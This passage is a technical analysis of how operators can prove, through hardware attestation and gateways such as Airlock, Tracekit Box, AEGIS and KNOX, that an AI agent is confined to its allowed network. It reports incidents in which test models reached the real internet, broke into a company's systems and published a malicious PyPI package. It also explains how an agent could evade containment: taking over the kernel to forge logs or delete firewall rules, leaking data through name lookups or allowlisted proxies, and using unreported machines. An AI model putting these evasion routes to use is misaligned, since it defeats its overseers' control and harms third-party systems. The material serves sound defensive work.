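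A gateway built this way could list its allowlist, firewall rules, routes, name servers, proxy and expected number of network devices in one file. The boot program would apply the settings and halt if the machine differed from the file. A single launch measurement would then cover nearly every row of the table, and an auditor could review a new allowlist by reading one short file.

The auditor would still have to read the boot program, because a line in the file that lists one network device for the gateway has no effect if the program never counts the devices. Gloria Z also warns that including a program in a measurement does not guarantee that it will run, and that a compromised kernel could replace programs or alter configuration files after boot.

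### Changes after the check

Suppose an evaluator requests a report from the gateway at 9:00 and its measurements match the expected values. At 9:01 an administrator logs in and adds a firewall rule that lets the agent reach any address. If the evaluator asks again at 9:02 with a new nonce, the hardware signs a new report with the same launch measurement. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. More frequent checks will not reveal the new rule unless something has recorded it.

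The builder can lock the settings to make the change harder. On Linux, a program needs a privilege called `CAP_NET_ADMIN` to change the machine's firewall rules, routes or network devices. The boot program can apply the settings and then remove this privilege from itself and from every program it starts. It can also block the kernel from loading more modules until the next restart. Gloria Z notes that designs for private AI services often also leave out the command shell and remote login, which removes an administrator's usual means of access.

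A locked gateway has to restart whenever its policy changes. This is inconvenient for the operator but useful to the evaluator, because restarting with a new committed policy produces a new measurement. The lock depends on the kernel, though, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel code can remove the lock even if that code was measured correctly.

If the operator needs to change the policy while the gateway runs, the gateway can extend a register with each new policy before applying it. In the toy example, the register holds 90 after start-up. If the operator loads the loose allowlist, whose hash is 23, the register becomes 02, the remainder when 9023 is divided by 97. If the operator then restores the original list, whose hash is 58, the register becomes 64 rather than 90, so an evaluator who checks only at the end of the day still learns that the policy changed. The event log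 lists the policies the gateway loaded, in order.

With such a register, two reports, one before an evaluation run and one after, can cover the whole run. If the register holds the same value in both, the gateway recorded no policy change in between. The evaluator must also check that the VM did not restart, since a restart clears the register. The VM can make restarts detectable by creating a new key each time it starts and including the key's hash in every report.

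AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the run-time registers of Intel's TDX, but a small program inside the VM, running with more privileges than the kernel, can emulate a TPM. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta use this approach to measure the ACPI tables, before Meta chose its custom bootloader.

Run-time measurement relies on software to record its own changes accurately. A program that has taken over the kernel can alter the firewall rules without extending the register, which then keeps its approved value. Hess and colleagues raised a similar concern about a plan to run applications in containers inside Meta's VMs, with software in the VM measuring each container. They warned that an application that broke out of its container could generate reports with false container measurements and hide the breach. Their advice included blocking outbound requests from the containers.

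Repeated attestation limits how long an outdated result remains useful. The WhatsApp app originally accepted the same report and certificate for any number of connections. An attacker who extracted a VM's private key once could have impersonated that VM from an ordinary computer long after losing access to the machine. Meta now includes a nonce from each connection in the report, which makes an old key useless. However, someone who still controls the VM can request new reports.

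The list of approved measurements also goes out of date. The log proofs in Private Processing originally had no expiry date, so an engineer could have started an old VM image with a known flaw and still passed the check. Proofs for VM images now expire after three weeks. Enforcing an expiry date requires a correct clock, and a VM usually gets the time from its host. According to Meta, its VMs now use a hardware counter that the hypervisor cannot influence, and they set it at start-up from an authenticated time server.

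Finally, the operator can withhold something the machine needs, such as a key, unless the machine is in an approved state. A TPM can store a key and release it only while its registers hold chosen values. A remote key server can check an attestation report before releasing a key. Gloria Z recommends that model providers release the keys for decrypting their weights only after verifying the attestation report. Otherwise the weights may be decrypted on a machine that nobody has checked.

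A key server cannot take back a key that a machine has already received, so temporary credentials work better for network access. Suppose a package mirror accepts connections only from gateways with a credential that lasts ten minutes, and the key server issues a new one only after a good report. A gateway that records an unapproved change can then keep using the mirror for at most ten minutes. Shorter credentials reduce this window but make the system more fragile, because an outage at the key server soon stops all work. The mirror also has to enforce the rule, since a gateway with altered firewall rules could send traffic to other destinations without any credential.

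### Attesting properties instead of hashes

An evaluator wants to know that the gateway forwards traffic only to the listed machines. A matching hash establishes this only for someone who has reviewed that exact version, so every update requires another review.

In 2004, Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed an alternative called semantic remote attestation. Programs would run on a trusted virtual machine of the kind that runs Java code, which is a program that interprets other programs and is unrelated to a confidential VM. The hardware would attest the virtual machine by its hash. The virtual machine would then examine the program, monitor it as it ran and report on its properties. For a gateway, the virtual machine might report that the gateway blocks every connection outside the allowlist. The gateway's developers could then release new versions without changing the hash that the verifier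 had approved.

In the same year, Sadeghi and Stüble proposed property-based attestation. In their approach, a trusted third party can examine software configurations and certify those with a given property. A machine then proves that it runs one of the certified configurations without necessarily revealing which one. Besides the trouble with updates, they worried that hashes reveal exactly what software people use, and that companies could exploit this to exclude competitors' products.

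Both proposals move the work of judging software to another component or party. Haldar and colleagues' virtual machine becomes part of the trusted computing base and must be able to check the property. Under Sadeghi and Stüble's scheme, the certifier must judge each configuration correctly and withdraw its certificate if somebody finds a flaw.

A simple form of property-based attestation is practical today. An auditor can read the code of each release of a gateway program and sign a list of hashes for the releases that enforce the allowlist correctly. Evaluators who trust the auditor can accept any hash on the list without reading the code themselves.

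### AEGIS and the attestation of behaviour

A program can have all the certified properties and still use its access to do harm. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes attesting an agent's actions. The proposed system, AEGIS, is meant for scientific computing clusters, where an agent works with a researcher's full permissions. Instructions hidden in a shared data file could make such an agent act against its user and send data out through its permitted connection to a language model.

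AEGIS gives each agent a profile that lists the files, network destinations and tools it may use and how much data it may send. On every machine, a probe inside the kernel monitors six system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel to open, read and write files, open network connections, send data and start programs. Every second, a collector signs a bundle containing the agent's access log, its data counts and a hash of its process state. A central verifier compares the bundle with the profile. If it finds a violation, AEGIS can slow the job down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

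In tests on a server with an AMD processor, AEGIS detected all four attacks the researchers had built, in all three trials. Detection took about 500 milliseconds, mostly spent waiting for the next bundle, because the researchers launched each attack halfway through the one-second interval between bundles. With bundles every ten seconds, detection took five seconds. At the one-second setting, the median amount of data leaked before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes across the attacks.

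The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time at the one-second setting. The probe added more overhead, making opening files 24% slower, reading 28% slower and opening network connections 4% slower in tests that repeated a single system call continuously. Ordinary programs make these calls less often and would slow down less. In a controlled scaling study, the total overhead for a mixed workload rose from 1.1% with ten agents to 4% with 500.

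AEGIS raised no false alarms on six harmless workflows, but these contained only 42 actions in total. The detection results also come from a small sample of attacks that the researchers designed themselves. When they switched off any one of four specialised checks, AEGIS missed exactly one of the four attacks, so an attack that none of the checks covers might go unnoticed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that actions that fall in a gap in the profile do not count as violations.

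Like any log, AEGIS's records cover only the routes an agent tried, so they cannot prove a boundary claim. AEGIS also responds only after a violation, so data can leave before it acts. The test attacks sent very little data, but a one-gigabit connection can carry 125 megabytes in a second. The probe watches six system calls, but not `sendmsg`, which Linux programs can use to send a packet without an earlier connection because the call can include the destination address.

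Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, the collector and the cluster's scheduler are trustworthy, and they do not describe a signing key held in hardware. Their system suits a computing centre that wants to watch its own users' agents. An outsider who doubts the operator, however, would have to rely on bundles of logs that the operator both produced and signed.

If the operator ran the kernel, the probe and the collector in a confidential VM, an evaluator could use hardware attestation to check that the approved versions had started and that the signing key belonged to that VM. But the agent would still share a kernel with the software that monitors it, so an agent that took over the kernel could send the verifier false records. A gateway in a separate machine would not depend on the agent's kernel.

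## Placing the network gateway where the agent cannot change it

Confidential computing protects a virtual machine (the guest) from the host that runs it. Chip makers built it for customers who rent computers from a cloud company and don't want the company to read their data. A sandbox, by contrast, is meant to protect everyone else from the guest. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) cautions that a sandbox is effective only if all relevant effects of the program inside it pass through its controls.

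Putting an agent in a confidential VM therefore contains it only about as well as an ordinary VM would. The memory encryption adds no containment, because it protects the VM's memory from the host.

### A report from the agent's own machine

If the example gateway runs inside the agent's VM, an agent that takes over the kernel can delete even locked firewall rules, and later attestation reports will still show the approved value.

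Unlike an outside attacker, who must first find a way into a confidential VM, an agent runs its own code inside the VM, next to the firewall, from the start. A valid attestation report from the agent's machine is therefore good evidence of how a run began but poor evidence that the agent stayed contained during it.

Operators cannot rely on the model's training to close this gap. In prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, these attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Anthropic concludes that defences in the model are not enough on their own.

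Memory encryption also prevents the operator from using virtual-machine introspection, which Singh and colleagues list among the established sandbox techniques. In introspection, a privileged monitor outside the guest observes what happens inside it, for example by searching its memory for programs that shouldn't be there. With a confidential VM, the host sees only encrypted data. The operator then has to monitor the agent either from inside the VM, where the agent can attack the monitor, or from a point that all the agent's traffic must cross.

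Four existing designs put the network gateway in four different places.

### An enclave with one local channel

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves have no network device. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, an enclave also lacks persistent storage and remote login, and can communicate only with its parent instance, the ordinary cloud VM that started it. Their only link, according to AWS's *Getting started*, is a vsock, a connection between virtual machines that uses simple numbers instead of internet addresses.

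This containment is strong but limited. Even if an agent took over the enclave's kernel and deleted every firewall rule, it would still have no network card, because Amazon's hypervisor controls which devices the enclave has.

Most agents still need some network access, so a program on the parent has to relay their traffic. AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts* describes a narrow relay, supplied by Amazon, that connects enclaves to its key management service. The enclave and the service encrypt their session, so the parent cannot read it. Anjuna, which sells software for running applications in enclaves, supplies a much broader relay that gives an enclave outbound connections over TCP and UDP, the two protocols that carry nearly all internet traffic.

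The programs on the parent enforce the network policy, and the enclave's report does not cover them. An operator could replace a narrow relay with an open one without changing the enclave's measurement. Anjuna's relay needs a matching component inside the enclave, which an auditor could find in the measured image, but an agent that can write and run programs might build its own. A relying party therefore has to trust the operator to enforce the network boundary, in addition to trusting Amazon for the enclave.

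Moving the relay into a second enclave would not solve this. According to AWS's documentation, enclaves cannot communicate with each other, so the parent would still carry the traffic between the agent and the relay and could give the agent another route.

### A sandbox inside the confidential VM

Edgeless Systems' Continuum runs AI models on users' private data in a confidential computing environment. The inference code, which runs the model, comes from outside projects such as vLLM and changes often. Edgeless Systems judged it impractical to review every version and include it in the attestation, so Continuum confines this code to a sandbox within the protected environment.

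The sandbox is gVisor, a program that intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself, so the confined code has little direct contact with the real kernel. The inference code can communicate only with the GPU and an encryption proxy. Continuum thus provides both kinds of protection, using memory encryption to keep the host out and gVisor to confine the inference code. An evaluator can check the sandbox and the proxy without reading the inference code.

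In Continuum, the sandbox, the proxy and the confined code share one VM, so code that broke out of gVisor could attack the proxy directly, and encryption would hide the attack from the host. Edgeless Systems designed Continuum to stop ordinary inference software from leaking data. An agent that writes its own programs and tries to escape would test gVisor much harder.

### A trusted host that signs its decisions

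*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system whose gateway runs on the host, which users must trust completely. Tracekit Box, which was at an early version in October 2026, runs each job in its own micro-VM, a small virtual machine with few emulated devices. The micro-VM has no network card, and everything enters and leaves through vsock ports served by a program on the host. That program asks a separate signer to apply the policy and sign a record of the decision for each command the host starts in the VM, each outbound connection, and each file change the host accepts back.

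For a connection to an allowlisted site, the host looks up the site's numeric address itself. It refuses private addresses and those of cloud metadata services, which can give credentials to programs on cloud machines. It then asks the signer for a decision and connects to the same address it checked. A request for an unlisted site waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

The micro-VM holds placeholders instead of real passwords and keys. The host substitutes the real credential only in requests to the site the operator supplied it for, so an agent that steals a placeholder cannot use it elsewhere.

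Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, including refusing a metadata address and blocking a misplaced credential. Each check was a scripted test of one case, and Ghosh notes that nobody has yet put a capable agent in the box and told it to escape. He also sent large numbers of malformed inputs to the parts of the system that read untrusted data and found nine faults, which have since been fixed. The worst could have sent a real credential to the wrong website while the signed record named the right one. A faulty gateway can sign a false record because a signature shows only that nobody altered the record afterwards.

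Tracekit Box has no hardware attestation. In all the runs Ghosh published, the signer ran under the same user account as the host program, so any process under that account could have forged a record. Readers also have to trust the record's statement that the job ran in a box. The tool is useful to an operator who distrusts its own agents, but of little use to outsiders who don't trust the operator.

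### A second confidential VM for the gateway

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026), by researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, describes a design that trusts neither the agent nor the host. It uses two confidential VMs. One runs the agent and its tools, and the other, the Airlock VM, runs the gateway and holds the credentials. The hardware isolates the VMs from each other and from the host, so the barrier that normally keeps a cloud company out of a customer's VM also keeps the agent out of the gateway.

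The prototype uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), Arm's counterpart to Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The agent's VM has no network card or disk of its own. It has one virtual device for network connections and one for files, and the Airlock VM serves both. The host normally serves such devices and can read or alter the data passing through them. In Airlock, the data travels through memory that only the two VMs can access. Trusted firmware called the Realm Management Monitor controls this access, and the researchers modified the firmware so that the VMs can notify each other without going through the host.

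The software in the two VMs is a version of OpenShell, Nvidia's system for running agents under a policy. If the agent tries to download a package over an encrypted web connection, the request takes this path:

1. A small process in the agent's VM, the broker, intercepts the request to open a connection.
2. The broker passes the request through the shared memory to the supervisor, the program in the Airlock VM that acts as the network gateway.
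3. The supervisor checks the request against the network policy, including its destination and HTTP method.
4. The Airlock VM sends a record of the connection to an outside ledger and waits for confirmation.
5. The Airlock VM opens the connection through its own network card and relays the data. If the site requires a key, the supervisor replaces the fake key that the agent holds with the real one.

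An agent that takes over the broker, or the whole kernel of its VM, can send the supervisor any request. It still cannot reach any new destinations, because the supervisor treats every request as hostile and applies the same policy. The Airlock VM also refuses connections initiated by the agent's VM, which leaves the agent fewer ways to attack the supervisor.

#### What the report and the ledger prove

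A report from a gateway VM normally does not show whether the agent's traffic has to pass through that gateway. In Airlock, each VM has a policy that identifies the other by its launch measurement. The firmware checks that the policies agree and match the actual measurements. It then gives the two VMs exclusive access to their shared memory and prevents the agent's VM from sharing memory with the host. Neither VM can change its policy afterwards.

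A verifier can use the Airlock VM's attestation report to check the gateway's software, the identity of the agent's VM and the private memory that joins them. None of the other three placements provides hardware evidence that the agent's VM is tied to its gateway. However, the evidence covers only the machine, not what the gateway's network card is connected to.

The user supplies the allowlist when creating an agent, so it is not part of the launch measurement. Instead, the ledger program in the Airlock VM records the hash of every policy it loads, along with file operations, connections and name lookups. Each record includes the previous record's hash. The program sends batches of records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but does not change or remove old ones.

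The first record in the chain is the Airlock VM's attestation report, which contains a hash of the certificate for the ledger program's key. An evaluator can therefore trace a connection back to the policy in force, the gateway software and the chip. The evaluator must still compare the recorded policy with the one the operator claimed to use, because an operator could load a loose policy and record it accurately.

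Each new encrypted web connection waits until the ledger confirms its record, so an agent that later took over the Airlock VM could not erase that record. File operations, unencrypted web requests and name lookups do not wait, so the agent might erase their records from the last few seconds before the takeover. A verifier could not trust any records made after it. The ledger program writes a record every ten seconds even when nothing is happening, so a verifier can tell an idle agent from a stopped program.

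#### What Airlock assumes

Abdollahi and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the agent from the start and fully controls its VM. The host may also be malicious and cooperate with the agent. Airlock's guarantees depend on the hardware, the firmware and everything in the Airlock VM, which includes a Linux kernel, the supervisor and the programs that serve the two devices. These components must correctly handle whatever the agent sends them, and a flaw in one of them could give the agent control of the gateway.

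The agent and a malicious host could still communicate slowly. The agent's VM hands control to the host when it reads certain device settings, and the agent could encode data in the values or timing of these operations. This channel matters if the relying party suspects the operator, who controls the host and its internet connection. Airlock's guarantees do not cover physical attacks, attempts to shut the system down, or misuse of permitted remote services.

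#### Speed and missing attack tests

No processor with Arm CCA was on sale when the researchers built Airlock. They checked its functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a small development board that imitates CCA in software, so the timings are approximate.

| Measurement | Comparison system | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Notification between two VMs and reply | 38.5 microseconds, through the host | 9.9 microseconds |
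| 64-byte message and reply | 35.3 microseconds, within one VM | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256-kilobyte message and reply | 171.8 microseconds, within one VM | 374.5 microseconds |
| Average agent task | 85.7 seconds, within one VM | 91.4 seconds, or 95.0 with the ledger |

Short messages were slightly faster than in the ordinary arrangement, but the rate for large transfers fell by 51–70%. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%, though small writes that had to reach the disk before the program could continue took about two and a half times as long.

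The researchers ran 12 agent tasks from a benchmark of everyday computer work six times each, using an agent that called an OpenAI model over the internet. Time spent on the local machine rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task, but users would barely notice because waiting for the model took over 70% of the total time. The ledger delayed each new encrypted connection by about a quarter of a second, which added 3.8 seconds per task. The slower transfers would affect a workload that moves large datasets more than they affected these tasks.

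The researchers report no attack tests. They argue from the design that a compromised agent could not get past the gateway, which is reasonable if the gateway's code is sound. Nobody has yet shown how Airlock or Tracekit Box holds up against an agent skilled at finding flaws, the kind of agent both are meant to contain.

An operator also can't install Airlock on today's Intel or AMD servers. Intel would have to extend the TDX module, and Abdollahi and colleagues expect AMD's system to be harder to adapt. As alternatives, they suggest running the gateway and the agent at different privilege levels inside one confidential VM, or moving the gateway to a network card with its own processor. Nvidia is promoting the second approach under the name Sentry.

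### Attesting each decision

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) attests what an agent does during a task, including actions that involve no network connection. It is designed for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised trials that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up.

Before the agent reads any outside material, a model called the planner turns the user's request into a manifest. The manifest lists the expected tool calls in order, the system calls that those tools need and the regulations that apply. A second model, the executor, then carries out the task. A monitor blocks any tool call the executor proposes if the tool, its inputs or its place in the sequence differs from the manifest. Another model judges whether the action complies with the regulations.

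KNOX adds a record of every decision to a hash chain:

c_i = H(c_{i−1} ‖ seq_i ‖ m_i)

Here m_i is the hash of record i, seq_i is its position in the sequence and c_i is the chain's new value. This is the extend operation of a TPM register with a counter added. An Intel attestation report contains the final value, which changes if anyone drops, alters or reorders a record. Several regulators can check the same evidence without trusting one another. Duddu and colleagues measured the overhead of attestation at under 1%, although they used stand-in tools that returned placeholder responses.

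KNOX gives an evaluator a fuller account of the agent's actions than Airlock does, but weaker evidence of containment, because its planner, executor and monitor all run in one confidential VM. An executor that took over the kernel could tamper with the monitor and have the hardware sign a false history. Duddu and colleagues assume that attackers can only plant instructions in external content, and that both models come from trusted public sources.

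KNOX restricts the executor's system calls, which would make such a takeover harder. But Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the attestation report alone does not prove that the VM installed these restrictions. They propose recording the restrictions in a run-time register and leave this for future work.

A fixed plan also requires someone to predict the steps of a task. This is possible when the task is to summarise reviews and email the result, but not when a test is meant to show what an agent will attempt when left to find its own way. Where a plan is possible, an operator could run a monitor like KNOX's in a separate VM, and Abdollahi and colleagues expect Airlock to work alongside policies on tool calls.

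### Comparing the placements

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which the Coder executive used to grade OpenAI's sandbox, gives a rough way to compare these designs. Its developer, georgebuilds, describes it there as a first version awaiting community review. TechRadar dates it to March 2026 and notes that nearly all its published product scores are based on documentation rather than hands-on tests.

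*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* scores the strength of a network boundary from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means there is no restriction, and 1 means the confined program can ignore the control, as it can with a proxy setting. A boundary scores 2 if separate software enforces a policy that the operator can reconfigure, and 3 if the kernel enforces the policy and even the operator cannot weaken it during the session. It scores 4 if the program has no network device.

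The table applies these rules to the designs as their makers describe them.

| Placement | Who or what enforces the policy | What an outsider must trust | What the hardware attests | Network strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall in the agent's VM | The agent's own kernel | The chip maker and that kernel | The VM at launch | 3 if locked, 1 if the agent can change the rules |
| Nitro Enclave | Programs on the parent instance | Amazon and the operator | The enclave's image | 4 with no relay, 2 with a filtering relay, 0 with an open one |
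| Continuum | gVisor, inside the confidential VM | The chip maker, gVisor and the proxy | The protected environment, but not the inference code | At most 3 |
| Tracekit Box | A proxy and a signer on the host | The operator and the host | Nothing | 2 |
| Airlock | The supervisor in a second confidential VM | The chip maker, the firmware and the Airlock VM's software | The Airlock VM's software and its link to the agent's VM | 2 |
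| KNOX | A monitor and kernel restrictions in the agent's VM | The chip makers and the VM's kernel | The VM at launch, the manifest and each decision | At most 3 |

Tracekit Box and Airlock would score 4 if they let nothing out, because their agents have no network card. They score 2 because a program with a replaceable policy controls what passes through the remaining channel. An outsider can verify Airlock's gateway but has to take Tracekit Box's on trust. The scores don't reflect this difference because the taxonomy rates how hard a control is to bypass, how detailed it is and where it can run, but not whether an outsider can check it.

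The scale can also mislead about confidential VMs. They score a 4 on its separate measure of isolation because even the hypervisor cannot read their memory, but this protection does nothing to contain the agent.

An evaluator who distrusts the operator should therefore prefer Airlock's arrangement, even though kernel restrictions in the agent's own VM can score higher. Those restrictions fail once the agent compromises the kernel, whereas in Airlock the agent would have to compromise its own VM and then the gateway's.

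### What a correct gateway still lets out

A gateway that works perfectly still lets the agent send data to every destination on the allowlist. Ghosh sums up this limit of Tracekit Box as "who, not what". Most web traffic is encrypted, so unless the gateway decrypts a connection, it can check little more than the destination's name and port. By default, Tracekit Box decrypts traffic only for sites that have a credential attached. It can also decrypt all permitted web traffic, but some programs then fail to connect. Even with decryption, an agent could hide data in a request that looks normal.

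A site on the allowlist may forward an agent's data to sites that are not on it. Ghosh gives the example of the public proxy for Go modules, which fetches modules from whatever site a request names. An agent that may contact only this proxy can use it to send data to a site the agent chooses. This transitive path doesn't require a flaw in the proxy, because the proxy is designed to fetch from other sites. The only remedy Ghosh offers is a shorter allowlist.

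Limits on the volume of outgoing data help protect large secrets but not small ones. At one kilobyte per second, sending out a terabyte of model weights would take more than 30 years, but sending out a password or the answer key to a test would take only seconds.

Name lookups need separate control because they can carry data out even if the gateway then refuses the connection. When a computer looks up a site's numeric address, the name itself may reach a server run by the domain's owner. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training environment reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which its network filter did not cover.

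Tracekit Box prevents the agent from looking up domain names, and the host looks up an unlisted name only after both the signer and a person have approved the connection. In Airlock, lookups pass through the supervisor and the ledger program records them, but they don't wait for confirmation. An operator with a short allowlist can avoid lookups by using fixed IP addresses.

The model itself may be one of the allowed destinations. In Airlock's tests, each task opened an average of 14.6 new encrypted connections, mostly to call OpenAI's model, and everything the agent put in a prompt left the machine through those calls. An operator who makes a claim about such an environment's network boundary has to name the model's provider as a destination and explain what the provider's systems can reach on the agent's behalf.

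## Network paths outside the attested machine

An attested gateway controls only the traffic that reaches it. The operator must also show that the agent has no route around the gateway, and such a route would probably run through equipment that no attestation report covers.

### A diagram with a missing arrow

Suppose an operator's environment has five parts:

- an agent machine, where the agent runs in a confidential VM;
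- a switch, which passes traffic between the machines plugged into it;
- a gateway, with one network card on the switch and another on a private cable to the package mirror;
- a package mirror, which downloads software from the internet;
- a cloud control plane, the software that administrators use to create machines, attach network cards and set the switch's rules.

The internet, standing for every outside system, is a sixth point in the diagram. The operator draws this route for outgoing data:

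agent machine → switch → gateway → package mirror → internet

Administrators log in to the control plane from outside, so there is also an arrow from the control plane to the internet.

The operator claims that every path from the agent to the internet passes through the gateway. Six points allow 30 possible arrows between them, and the claim requires six of those arrows to be absent. Unless it passes through the gateway, the agent's data should get no further than the switch. So neither the agent machine nor the switch may have an arrow to the mirror, the control plane or the internet, because all three lead outside.

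An evaluator requests attestation reports from the agent machine, the gateway and the mirror, and all three pass every check. The boot program in the agent's VM found only one network device, which is some evidence that the agent machine's only link is to the switch. However, the reports do not show where the switch sends traffic.

Suppose an engineer installed a driver on the agent machine the week before. To do this, she used the control plane to let the switch pass that machine's traffic straight to the building's internet router. She forgot to remove the rule, so the agent can reach any address on the internet. The three attested machines still run approved software with approved settings, so their new reports will also match. The gateway's log will show nothing wrong because the agent's traffic bypasses the gateway.

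A missing arrow can hide a path around the gateway, so the operator's diagram supports the claim only if it shows every connection that exists. An arrow for a connection that doesn't exist can only make the evaluator too cautious. The evaluator should therefore draw an arrow wherever nobody has shown that there isn't a connection, and then check whether the gateway still blocks every path. In this example, the evaluator would have drawn an arrow from the switch to the internet and concluded that the operator had not proved its claim.

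The operator's list of systems may be incomplete. The host that runs the agent's VM has its own network card and can exchange data with the VM. Many servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer with its own network port, through which administrators can restart the server remotely. In a cloud, a VM can often query a metadata service through its ordinary network card, so counting the VM's network cards does not rule out a link to the control plane.

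Any person or program that can log in to the control plane can add a network path at any time, so all of them belong to the trusted computing base, although no measurement includes them. Airlock avoids part of this problem because its report ties the agent's VM directly to the gateway, but an evaluator still has to find out what the gateway's network card connects to.

### A second machine that nobody reports

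An operator could keep the attested environment sealed and run the agent somewhere else. Gloria Z, writing as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this a gaping hole in plans to govern AI through attestation. A hypervisor that hosts a compliant confidential VM can start another that runs a different model or has no monitoring. The hardware isolates the two VMs, so the attested one cannot detect the other.

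She is concerned with a treaty that limits the training of powerful models. She imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second. In the attestation reports, every GPU appears fully occupied with permitted work, but the operator diverts 1% of the computing power. At 10^17 operations per second, that share reaches 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in about 116 days. She rounds this to 100 days and calls the calculation rough.

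A hidden machine can break a network boundary claim without much computing power. An operator needs only one unreported VM that has an internet connection and can run the agent or call a model running elsewhere.

How much an unreported machine matters depends on the relying party. A customer who has bought an evaluation mainly wants to know that the results came from the sealed environment. The attested VM could sign each transcript with a key whose hash appears in its report, and the customer could reject any transcript without that signature. Signed transcripts would not reassure a potential target of an escaped agent, because the agent could still attack from the unreported machine.

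If the operator is an outside evaluator, the model's developer can encrypt the weights and release the key only to machines with a good attestation report, so a second, unattested machine never gets a usable copy. But a developer that tests its own model already has the weights and can load them on any machine.

Gloria Z calls the missing property completeness, meaning an upper limit on the computing power that the operator leaves undeclared. One approach is to require every chip in the facility to attest. Auditors could also compare the declared work with the building's power use and network traffic, or with performance counters inside the chips, although attackers can use such counters to extract secrets from a TEE. They could make surprise requests for a calculation that a GPU can finish in time only if it already holds the declared model in memory. They could also rerun declared workloads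 chosen at random.

These methods look for large amounts of missing computation, and Gloria Z is unsure how fine-grained the power and network signals can be. The methods would probably miss one small VM that mostly waits for replies from a model. They also need a complete list of chips, which requires someone to inspect the building or track the chips from the factory.

### The Anthropic and Irregular incidents

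A link can go unrecorded even if nobody intends to deceive. Anthropic tests its models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information, called the flag. The security company Irregular built and helped run some of these exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines did have internet access, and the prompts didn't limit where the models could look for the flag.

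Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, which led to a misconfiguration that neither noticed. Neither company's account identifies the misconfigured setting. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. It had reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and the incidents involved six of them.

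In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target, a fictional company. A real company's website had the same name, and the model broke into that company's systems. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped after concluding that the target was real.

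On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems during another exercise built by the same partner. The July search had missed this incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, which has agreed to investigate independently. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further incidents of similar severity.

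The open connection was easy to miss because the models stayed inside the simulation in almost all runs. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* (2026) reports incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run, after hundreds of turns. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had finished. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

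The logs were also full of attacks, because attacking is the task in these exercises. According to Irregular, ordinary monitoring tools flag most of the permitted actions as dangerous, so spotting an action outside an exercise requires knowing how that exercise was designed. The company usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests that includes thousands of simulations. By the time of its announcement, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three affected organisations identified in July, and neither had detected the intrusion.

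The models did not have to break out of anything, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction on this point. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved, so Anthropic was not the only customer affected.

Anthropic at first thought that the models had mostly mistaken real systems for simulated ones. After further experiments, it concluded that their reasoning was biased towards believing the systems were simulated. The internal research model spent considerable time testing whether its internet connection was real, and decided that it was inside a full replica of the internet. It later recognised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran parts of the transcript, the model usually continued the attack. An operator cannot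 rely on a model to notice that a boundary is open and stay inside it.

### Which check would have caught the error

An attestation report from the test machine would probably have passed, because the reference value would have come from the environment as Irregular built it. If the error was in that build, the reference value would have included the same error. If it was in the surrounding network, the report would not have covered it. Attestation might still have helped indirectly, because someone has to write down a machine's settings before anyone can approve them, and an Anthropic engineer who read a rule permitting all outgoing traffic might have objected.

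An attested gateway with an empty allowlist would have stopped the models if it had been their only route to the internet. But Anthropic describes at least one of the test containers as having direct internet access, and a gateway cannot block a connection that bypasses it. The companies might also have approved an allowlist that was too loose, because they disagreed without realising it about whether the exercise was offline.

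An outbound connection test would almost certainly have found the problem. Before each run, a program on the test machine tries to contact a known server on the internet, and the run starts only if the attempt fails. The test takes seconds and needs no special hardware. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It also searched recent evaluations run on its own infrastructure and found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. Anthropic now asks outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated.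 By default, the environment may connect only to the model's API.

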